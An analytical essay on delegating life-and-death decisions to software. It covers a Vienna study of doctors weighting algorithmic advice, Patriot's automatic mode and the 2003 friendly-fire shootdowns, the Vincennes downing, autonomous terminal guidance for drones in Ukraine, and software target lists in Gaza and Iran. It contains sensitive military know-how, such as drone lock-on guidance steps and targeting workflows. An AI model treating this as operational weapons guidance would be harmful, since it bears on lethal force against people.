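An algorithm can influence a medic's judgment even when she makes the final decision, as Laxar and colleagues found in Vienna between December 2021 and June 2022. They gave 32 doctors in anaesthesia and intensive care the records of 59 real, critically ill patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the probability of survival with intensive care, saw a program's estimate, revised her own, and decided whether to admit the patient. The doctors had four hours for all 59 patients and typically took about three.

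Laxar and colleagues measured influence as weight on advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A doctor who first estimates 60 percent, sees advice of 30 percent and settles on 50 percent has moved 10 of the 30 points towards the program's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.33. The median weight in the study was also 0.33. Doctors ignored the advice in 30 percent of cases, and in the rest the median doctor moved halfway towards it, but their median trust in the software afterwards was only 4 out of 10.

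The median change was 4 percentage points, which can matter near the threshold for admission. Each extra point of estimated survival multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16, so 4 points multiply them by about 1.8. If the association between estimates and admissions is causal, a 4-point rise would lift a patient's chance of a bed from 50 percent to about 64 percent, and a 4-point fall would lower it to about 36 percent. The program could therefore have changed the result for some patients, even though nobody delegated these decisions to it.

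The doctors saw the same predetermined estimate from what they believed were two systems, one of which explained its estimates. The explanation was a chart of real and fictional factors with random values, and it made no significant difference to the weight on advice, which was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without. When the researchers asked again in February 2023, doctors remembered trusting the explaining system more, at 7 out of 10 compared with 4. The result suggests that explanations may raise reported trust without changing what doctors do, though a test with a meaningless chart can't show the effect of a good explanation.

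The experiment does not show whether the doctors were right to follow the advice. To find out, researchers would need to include advice they know is wrong and report how often doctors override it. They would also need to repeat the test with medics, who have less time and no patient records.

### Arguments for and against delegation

The case for delegation is strongest where no expert is available. If two soldiers are bleeding and the nearest surgeon is four hours away, the alternative to a program's ranking may be a frightened rifleman's guess. A program much worse than a surgeon could still be worth using. But the rifleman has to describe the wounds to it, and if he can't recognise shock, he may enter the wrong facts. He is also present and able to act, so a program that advises him would provide most of the benefit while leaving the decision to him.

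The case for taking people out of the decision is stronger in a mass-casualty event. A medic who spends one minute assessing each of forty casualties needs forty minutes to assess them all, while a program with working sensors could rank all forty at once and update the list as their condition changed. But faster ranking saves lives only if somebody is free to act on it. With two medics for forty casualties, the shortage of medics may cause more deaths than the time spent deciding.

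Software also doesn't get tired. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that sleep loss and burnout lead to medical errors, and that health workers have unconscious biases about as strong as other people's. A program can apply the same standard to the first casualty and the two-hundredth. But a program that underestimates internal bleeding will do so in every unit that uses it, whereas a medic with the same fault harms only her own patients. Once someone finds the program's fault, though, one update can correct it everywhere.

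Opponents of delegation object that nobody would answer for a death. In *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Rojahn, Palu and colleagues (2023) describe an objection to DARPA's work that bereaved families want to know that whoever was responsible feels regret or did their best, and a machine can offer neither. An army can respond by naming the officer who approved the program and its settings, and punishing that officer if the approval was reckless. This would preserve legal accountability, but the officer could not honestly tell a mother that he had done his best for her son, because he had never considered the son's case. Whether that loss outweighs a lower death rate is a question of values. Human triage does not always give families a proper answer either, since a medic under fire may be unable to recall why one man had to wait for treatment.

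Bias in training data is easier to address. Evaluators can enter the same casualty twice, changing only his nationality or skin tone, and see whether his rank changes. They can repeat this thousands of times, which they couldn't do with a human medic, who would soon notice. But this tests only how the program ranks the information it receives. If a camera misses a wound because the casualty has dark skin, the program will rank him too low even if it passes this test, so evaluators have to test the sensors as well.

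An algorithm tuned to one commander could apply that person's values across an entire force. Armies already do something similar when they order all medics to follow one triage protocol, which at least means that a casualty's chances don't depend on who finds him. But doctors can read and dispute a protocol, whereas few would know what a risk-aversion target of 0.7 implied for their patients. Tuning a separate algorithm for each hospital would limit one commander's influence, but two soldiers with identical wounds might then receive different priorities in neighbouring hospitals. An army could reduce the problem by publishing its targets with worked cases and using them only for choices that the law leaves open.

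The patients have not consented to how the program ranks them, but this objection also applies to human triage, since an unconscious soldier does not consent to the medic's priorities. An army could at least tell its soldiers beforehand how the program ranks casualties and ask for their views. Their consent would not release it from Article 12, because Article 7 of the Convention prevents the wounded from renouncing their rights, even in part. Enemy soldiers and civilians would have no say, which is a strong reason to limit the program to medical criteria that don't depend on whose side a patient is on.

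Public opinion gives some idea of what patients would accept, though it is a poor substitute for consent. In March 2021, Rojahn and colleagues surveyed 203 Americans and weighted the answers to match the population. When asked whether a human professional or a computer algorithm should make triage decisions in an emergency room, 92.6 percent chose the human, and 87.9 percent did so for decisions to discharge a patient. Yet most respondents, about 70 percent judging from the published test statistic, thought the human more likely to make culturally biased decisions. Respondents could not choose a combination of human and algorithm, and they split almost evenly on whether they would trust their own doctor to use AI for a diagnosis. The survey also predates most people's experience of capable AI.

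Rolison and colleagues found that such preferences can change. They asked 50 British residents what good triage requires, and 84 percent mentioned communication, while 34 percent mentioned bias. In a survey of 800 people, the public saw staff as having more agency and emotional experience, and computer programs as making fewer errors and being less biased. In three further studies, with 371, 181 and 378 participants, people came to prefer the program when it performed better than average or better than the staff, especially at avoiding bias and error. Rolison and colleagues cite earlier work by Longoni and others in which people still preferred a physician after learning that a program performed better. The results may differ because the earlier work gave participants a single overall comparison, while Rolison and colleagues described performance on separate qualities. An army that wants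 its soldiers to accept such a program would therefore do well to publish how often the program and its medics make each kind of mistake.

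## Weapons that fire without approval of each shot: Patriot and attack drones in Ukraine

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, has had a mode that can fire without a person's approval since the system was introduced in 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In Ukraine, small attack drones can now finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Armies say that Patriot needs its automatic mode because missiles arrive too fast for people to approve every shot, and that drones need to finish attacks alone because the enemy jams their pilots' radio links.

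### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control station for the crew. When the radar detects an object, software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars such as Patriot's). The software uses the object's flight path and other features, including its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The battery transmits this query in code, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Like an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed doesn't answer.

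In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode took its firing logic from Safeguard, an older system that the Army had built to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, learned this from one of the contractor's engineers. No friendly aircraft fly at the edge of space, and the Army would have tolerated many errors in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning bombers, where objects are much easier to confuse. The Army therefore told crews in its first instructions not to use the automatic mode.

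In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for operators to direct each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with Patriot and, in Hawley's account, began to trust the mode far too readily, while also cutting training and putting less experienced people in the control stations. He warned about this in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

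### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait after flying over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado and killed both men aboard instantly.

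The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes, most of which arose before the crew saw the symbol. Programmers had based the criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types in use worldwide, so they were broad enough that a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

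The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the word here refers to the battery's limited communications, not its software. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They made the decision knowing little about what else was flying nearby.

The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, and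 found no negligence.

Accounts differ on how much the machine did in this case. The British inquiry describes a crew who launched the missile themselves, while Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic operation. The difference matters for a legal account of who fired. It matters less for judging how useful the human check was, because the crew had no independent information about the object and their instructors had taught them to believe the screen.

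### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire an interceptor until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people a chance to check the target again before firing.

On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the batteries prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, a type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

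Formally, a person had retained control over every launch, but the safeguard failed because one switch was used both to prepare the system and to shoot. The director thought he was only choosing whether to be prepared.

US Central Command gave a somewhat different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and became more confident as their reports agreed, and that the centre then ordered two launches. The published summary doesn't explain how they could have mistaken an aircraft for something much faster. The false track Hawley describes would explain it, though he was writing from memory more than a decade later. Hawley also says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, while Central Command said it had decided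 against any punishment, so perhaps someone senior rejected the recommendation.

If Central Command is right about the agreement between batteries, the crews should have taken less reassurance from it than they did. Suppose two batteries each mistake one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same aircraft one time in a million. If the same software flaw or interference causes both errors, that rises to one time in 1,000, and the second battery adds no evidence.

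### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so even a very accurate classifier would produce many false warnings. If it mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, crews would see 41 false missiles and nine real ones, and 82 percent of the warnings would be wrong. At one flight in 10,000, nearly a third would still be wrong. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was only about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18 percent of its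 11 engagements. An operator deciding whether a missile symbol is real needs an error rate like the second, calculated per engagement rather than per sortie.

The board blamed weak links between air-defence systems and the poor performance of IFF, which exercises had already exposed. It also found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

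Hawley agrees about the problem but is less hopeful about fixing it. An Army general had asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that anyone can do it reliably. He argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He also argues that more automation often requires more expertise from operators, because the machine handles the easy cases and leaves them the unusual ones. The Army has since added false alarms to its training and taught crews to question the software, but in operational tests Hawley still saw crews make errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as expected.

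After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to ask permission, and it was lucky that no more came.

### Fifty seconds

A time budget shows why air defence can't always wait for approval. If a radar detects a missile at 15 kilometres and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it will arrive in

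15,000 m ÷ 300 m/s = 50 seconds

The crew can't spend all 50 seconds deciding. Suppose the radar and software need 10 seconds to track and classify the missile, and the crew has to destroy it at least 3 kilometres away, a point it reaches after 40 seconds. An interceptor that averages 600 metres a second takes 5 seconds to get there, so it must leave by the 35th second. That gives a person 25 seconds. Changing one assumption at a time has a large effect:

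| Attack | Time for a person to decide |
|---|---|
| One missile at 300 metres a second | 25 seconds |
| The same, but with a first interception at 6 kilometres to allow a second try | 10 seconds |
| Five missiles at once, which one person handles in turn | 5 seconds each |
| One missile at 600 metres a second | 5 seconds |
| One missile at 900 metres a second | None |

In the last case, the interceptor would have to launch before the software had finished classifying the missile. Nobody can approve that shot, so people have to decide beforehand which flight paths count as a missile, which part of the sky to defend and when to switch to automatic mode.

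For close defence, many armed forces accept weapons that fire without approval of each shot. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on ships. If too many missiles are approaching, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and shoots them. Horowitz says about 40 militaries have used some kind of autonomous weapon since the 1980s. Despite his criticism, Hawley also thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He warns that operators who distrust the machine too much can be overwhelmed.

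Engineers and commanders can spend months choosing and testing settings beforehand, but they have to decide about objects nobody has seen yet. The people who wrote the criteria that matched the Tornado were preparing for any war, and nobody had narrowed the criteria for this war by the time the aircraft took off. Armies can also gain time by detecting missiles farther away. A radar that detected the same missile at 60 kilometres would give 200 seconds of warning instead of 50, although a missile flying close to the ground may stay hidden until it is near.

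ARI, an American policy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defence. This minimum would at least rule out veto periods too short for anyone to use. But the Patriot crew had about a minute before they shot down the Tornado, and they lacked a second source of information. Another minute with the same symbol might have helped, but only because the aircraft would have changed course.

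### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

A crew can also make a fatal mistake when the machine has the right data and people make the decision. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. The scheduled flight to Dubai headed towards the ship, and the Vincennes shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

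The ship's combat system, Aegis, detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away and tracked it accurately. But early on, an operator briefly picked up an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's equipment kept querying the area around the airfield unless someone moved its range setting by hand. He announced an F-14, and the people around him accepted the identification.

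The captain could have fired at 20 miles but held off. As the aircraft came closer without answering repeated radio warnings, another operator began reporting, eventually shouting, that it was descending and speeding up. The tapes show that it climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The officer advising the captain on air defence had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the report without checking. The large screen the captain was using could not show altitude in real time.

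The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a medical team's explanation, "scenario fulfillment". The operator was sure he was watching an attack, so he may have perceived what he expected an attacking aircraft to do and rejected the numbers that contradicted it. The captain learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within ten miles. He was busy with the gunboats for most of that time and relied on his subordinates to assess the aircraft.

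The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether the false descent mattered. General Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, an automatic system might still have shot down the airliner. It would have read the altitude correctly, but it would have fired anyway if its rule was to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached from a military airfield and ignored warnings.

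The shootdown is nevertheless a good argument against assuming that human control prevents errors. It also complicates the lesson from Patriot, whose crews believed their screens too readily, whereas the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe theirs. General advice to trust or distrust the machine would have been wrong in one of the cases. Operators need to know which outputs are measurements and which are guesses. Aegis had measured the airliner's altitude, and Patriot was inferring that the Tornado was a missile. (Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe pointed out, so the F-14 was a human guess.)

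### Why drones in Ukraine need onboard guidance

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by watching live video from its camera. A jammer can drown out the radio signals that carry the video and the pilot's commands. The connection tends to get worse near the target, because the drone is approaching the enemy's jammers, moving away from its own pilot, and dropping low enough for trees or hills to block the signal. A pilot who has found a tank and lined up the attack can lose the video a few hundred metres from the target.

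One solution is to trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. The cable can't be jammed, but it can break or the enemy can cut it. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, describes software that identifies and strikes targets as the next phase of the contest between drones and jammers. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explains that an FPV drone may need only an extra module with a camera and a chip to run such software.

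A simple version of guidance for the final approach works like this:

1. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video and decides to attack it.
2. The pilot marks it, and the software stores what that patch of the image looks like.
3. In each new video frame, the software finds the patch that matches best, usually close to where the last one was.
4. The software steers to keep the patch in the middle of the picture. If the camera covers 60 degrees across 640 pixels, a vehicle 64 pixels to the right is roughly 6 degrees off course, so the drone turns right.
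5. If the radio link fails, the drone repeats steps 3 and 4 until it hits something.

Once the pilot has chosen the target, the software steers the drone and tracks the object from frame to frame. It doesn't have to identify the object as a tank. It can still make mistakes, such as switching to a similar vehicle when smoke hides the original one.

The situation can also change after the pilot chooses a target. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* (2025), the software guides drones over the final 100 to 1,000 metres. At 20 metres a second, this takes 5 to 50 seconds. If the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target or the target's crew climb out with their hands raised.

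### Drones that select their own targets

Horowitz describes a weapon that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and looks for Russian tanks. An image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures, examines each object until it identifies one as a tank, which the weapon then attacks. The person who launched the weapon chose the area, the type of target and the time, but has never seen the vehicle it will hit.

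This requires much more of the software than following a marked patch does. Suppose the area contains two tanks and 200 other vehicles, and the classifier recognises both tanks but mistakes 2 percent of the others for tanks. It will label six vehicles as tanks, four of them wrongly. A pilot who looks at the vehicle before locking on can remove many of these errors. Without a pilot, the army has to narrow the area, raise the classifier's confidence threshold, or accept the errors.

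The boundary between drones whose pilots choose the target and drones that choose their own depends on how the software responds when a drone loses sight of a locked target. It might abandon the attack, continue to the target's last position, or look for something similar. In the last case, the drone chooses its own target, perhaps without the pilot knowing.

Drones that guide themselves on the final approach to a target (terminal guidance) are already common, but there is little evidence of drones that select targets independently. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who studied the subject for CSIS, a Washington research institute, told Nover (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, 2025) that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. CSIS found that existing systems may operate without direct human control but typically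 don't find, select and engage targets entirely on their own (reposted by Low, 2025). In 2026, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*) that Ukraine had "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance, but not fully independent weapons.

These are informed judgments rather than counts. To calculate a delegation share for Ukrainian drones, we would need to know how many attacks used software guidance, how many continued after the link to the operator failed, and in how many the software picked the target. Armies have good reasons not to publish these numbers.

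### What the hit rates measure

Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), gives the most widely quoted figures: autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful engagements from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, Ukraine would need an average of nearly seven drones per success without autonomous navigation and about 1.3 with it. Bondar calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent, but from 10 percent the improvement would be seven- to eightfold.

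Even half this gain would explain why both armies want the software. But Bondar adds that the precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point, so a successful engagement need not be a direct hit on a tank's weak spot. The rate also measures only whether drones reach their targets, not whether the pilots chose the right ones, so a strike on a civilian van could count as a success until someone inspects the wreck.

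Developers make similar claims. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes the TFL-1, a guidance module that reportedly costs about $50. By early 2026, more than 30 Ukrainian military formations were reportedly using it, and it was said to increase strike success up to four times over manually controlled drones. These figures appear to come from the company, and "up to" describes the best case. A fair test would send drones with and without the module against similar targets, under similar jamming and with equally skilled pilots, and count every drone launched.

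Bondar reports that recognition software now recognises targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions, compared with 300 metres previously. The longer range lets a pilot lock on before the drone reaches the worst of the jamming, and makes drones that search for their own targets more practical. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available models on data from the front. According to Bondar, the models need constant updates as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

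Euromaidan Press reports that soldiers need only 30 minutes of training to use the new drones. This can be consistent with Hawley's view that automation demands more expertise, because the jobs differ. A drone pilot has to choose a target and let go of the controls, whereas a Patriot operator must notice when the machine is wrong. Half an hour may be enough to learn how to mark a vehicle, but learning to predict when the tracker will jump to another one almost certainly takes longer.

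### What people still decide

Sharkey's scale runs from level 1, where a person deliberates about each target, to level 5, where a program selects and attacks targets alone. The systems fall roughly as follows:

| System | What people still decide | Sharkey's level |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes in 1988 | The target and the time to fire | 1 in form, though with little deliberation |
| Patriot in semi-automatic mode | Whether to approve a target that the software has classified | 3 |
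| Patriot in automatic mode | The mode, the area to defend and the criteria for targets, plus a veto on each shot | 4 |
| Drone with a target that a pilot has locked | The target and the time of attack | 1, or 2 if software suggested several targets |
| Drone that searches an area | The type of target, the area and the time of launch | 5 |

The F/A-18 shootdown shows that a system's level can depend on what its users understand. The tactical director believed Patriot would need another human decision before it fired, as at level 3, but the order to ready the launchers had left people with only a veto, as at level 4.

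The scale also rates a locked drone better than automatic Patriot, although a Patriot operator can abort an interceptor and a drone pilot who has lost the radio link cannot. Sharkey graded how a person selects or approves a target. Being able to abort afterwards may be just as important for a drone with a minute left to fly.

### How far speed and jamming justify delegation

The argument that human approval takes too long is strongest in missile defence. If a ship's crew wait too long, they may die, and few harmless objects fly at them as fast as a missile. The argument is weaker for most attack drones, because a parked truck will usually still be there in five minutes and the attacker can choose to come back. An artillery piece that is about to fire is a harder case, since the soldiers it is aiming at could be killed during the delay.

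For drones, jamming is the better argument for delegation. ARI considers lost communications the strongest case for taking people out of the immediate decision, because the weapon may otherwise be useless. It adds that the risk of an unintended attack is also greatest then, since nobody can recall the weapon. The argument works well for a drone that continues towards a target its pilot has already chosen. But an army could program a drone to abort its mission if the link fails before the pilot has found a target, and would lose only one cheap drone.

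Pilots may not always be able to choose a drone's target by radio. If jammers eventually cut the link 10 kilometres from the front, and software can recognise a tank from only 2 kilometres away, the drone will lose contact with its pilot before it can lock on. An army without enough fibre-optic drones would then have to choose between using drones that search for their own targets and using hardly any drones. It could limit the harm by sending the searching drones only after tanks, which civilians don't drive, and only into places that civilians have left.

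Such limits depend on the classifier working where the army uses it. ARI warns that a model trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another. For example, it says software trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do badly in Russia or Germany. Patriot's rules were explicit, so the British inquiry could identify the criteria that had matched the Tornado and recommend narrower ones. If an image classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank, investigators may have only the picture and a confidence score. Even after retraining the model on more tractors, they won't know which object it will get wrong next.

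## Target lists made by software and approved by people: Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, software helped draw up lists of targets, and people approved the strikes. Israeli intelligence officers have described reviews of about 20 seconds for each person the software had marked. The United States has not published how long its reviewers spent on targets in Iran, where it bombed a school on the first day of the war. The Israeli and US militaries both say that people make the final decisions, but how much those people decide depends on what the software has already done before they see a target.

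### From data to a strike

Armies name and divide the work differently, but it usually goes like this:

1. Sensors and surveillance collect data, and an analyst or a program detects a possible target in it.
2. The analyst or program scores the target, for example by how likely it is to be military or how much the enemy depends on it.
3. High-scoring targets go onto a list, with their locations. This step is called nomination.
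4. An officer approves or rejects each nomination, often with advice from lawyers and intelligence staff.
5. A crew carries out the attack.

According to press accounts, software did much of the first three steps in both wars:

| Step | Lavender in Gaza | Maven in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Searches surveillance data on most residents | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports |
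| Scoring | Rates how likely each person is to be a militant | Ranks targets by importance |
| Nomination | Lists people above a threshold that officers set | Recommends targets and helps choose weapons |
| Approval | Officers | Commanders and their staff |
| Attack | Aircrews | Aircraft and missile crews |

A mistake in an early step carries through all the later ones unless somebody goes back to the original evidence. If an analyst records a phone as a militant's and the militant then gives it to his cousin, the program will score the cousin's movements, nominate him as a target and supply his address. The approving officer will see a high score and a correct address for the wrong man.

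### Lavender

Six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war told the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine about a program called Lavender. Abraham (2024) reports in *'Lavender'* that the program analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated people from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas's military wing or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

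About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had picked someone. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

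Applied to the whole list, these figures imply:

37,000 people × 10 percent = 3,700 people marked in error

37,000 people × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

One officer working eight-hour shifts could have reviewed everyone in 26 days, but would have needed more than a year at five minutes a person.

Both results are rough. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and 20 seconds is one officer's estimate. The error rate comes from a sample. If staff checked 400 people and found 40 errors, for example, the true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people. Staff also judged Lavender against the army's own intelligence, which could be wrong about the same people.

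A classifier can make this many mistakes and still look extremely accurate because, as with Patriot's false alarms, harmless cases far outnumber targets. If Lavender rated all 2.3 million residents and wrongly marked 3,700 of them, it was wrong about only one civilian in about 600. The officers also said that the number of people marked changed with the threshold for counting someone as a militant. A lower threshold adds people with weaker links to the armed groups, so the share of errors probably rises. The 90 percent result therefore holds only for the threshold that staff tested.

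Checking the target's sex could catch some errors, because the armed groups' fighters were men, but it would miss any man who was wrongly marked. Suppose a quarter of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women. The check would remove those 925 women and leave 2,775 errors among 36,075 people, so the error rate would fall only from 10 to 7.7 percent.

The 10 percent figure also excludes the other people in the buildings that were bombed. Abraham's sources said that the army often bombed marked men at home and, for a junior militant, accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians. The Conversation describes a separate program, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the army when a marked man came home, often to his family. The limit on civilian deaths, which commanders set, may have affected the death toll more than Lavender's errors did.

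The Israeli military denied the central claim in a statement to The Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A database could hold a score for each person without being a list of approved targets, and officers could still approve almost everyone with a high score. The military and the officers disagree about whether analysts examined each target independently. The military cites its rules, while the officers describe what they did. Records of how long each review took and which files the reviewer opened could settle the matter.

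Later reporting has supported part of the officers' account. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Lavender gives people a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military does not predict this. The exact figures are less well supported. As Fortune (2024) notes, +972 shared its sources' accounts with The Guardian before publication, so The Guardian's story did not independently confirm them. No outside investigator has published an audit of the figures of 37,000 names, 10 percent and 20 seconds.

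### Maven in the war with Iran

The American program is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It draws on more than 150 kinds of data, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026.

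Maven also contained Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Livingstone (2026) writes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A draft saves a lawyer time, but a lawyer who starts from an argument for the strike may search less carefully for reasons against it.

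The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Accounts differ on how many came from software. Livingstone, citing The Washington Post, writes that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that period, while The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map, so this figure does not measure how much of the targeting was delegated to software.

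The tempo also isn't enough to show how carefully people reviewed the targets. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but staff can review many targets in parallel and begin days before the attack. Twenty people who each spent 24 working hours on the list would have had about 29 minutes per target, while five people working one 12-hour shift would have had less than four. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, their hours or how many targets they rejected.

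Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that people have final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. According to a military statement of 11 March, quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days.

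Saving this time could make targeting either safer or more dangerous. Suppose an analyst used to spend four hours gathering information about a site and one hour checking it. If software gathers the information in minutes, the analyst could use the saved time to check that site for longer or to move on to four more. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for finalising targets, which suggests that the military used at least some of the saved time to strike faster.

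### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In March, people briefed on a preliminary military investigation told The New York Times (2026) that the United States was responsible. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

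The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separated it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guards facility. According to The New York Times, officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

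CNN reported in July that the targeting system had flagged some Iranian records as old and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway to save time. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

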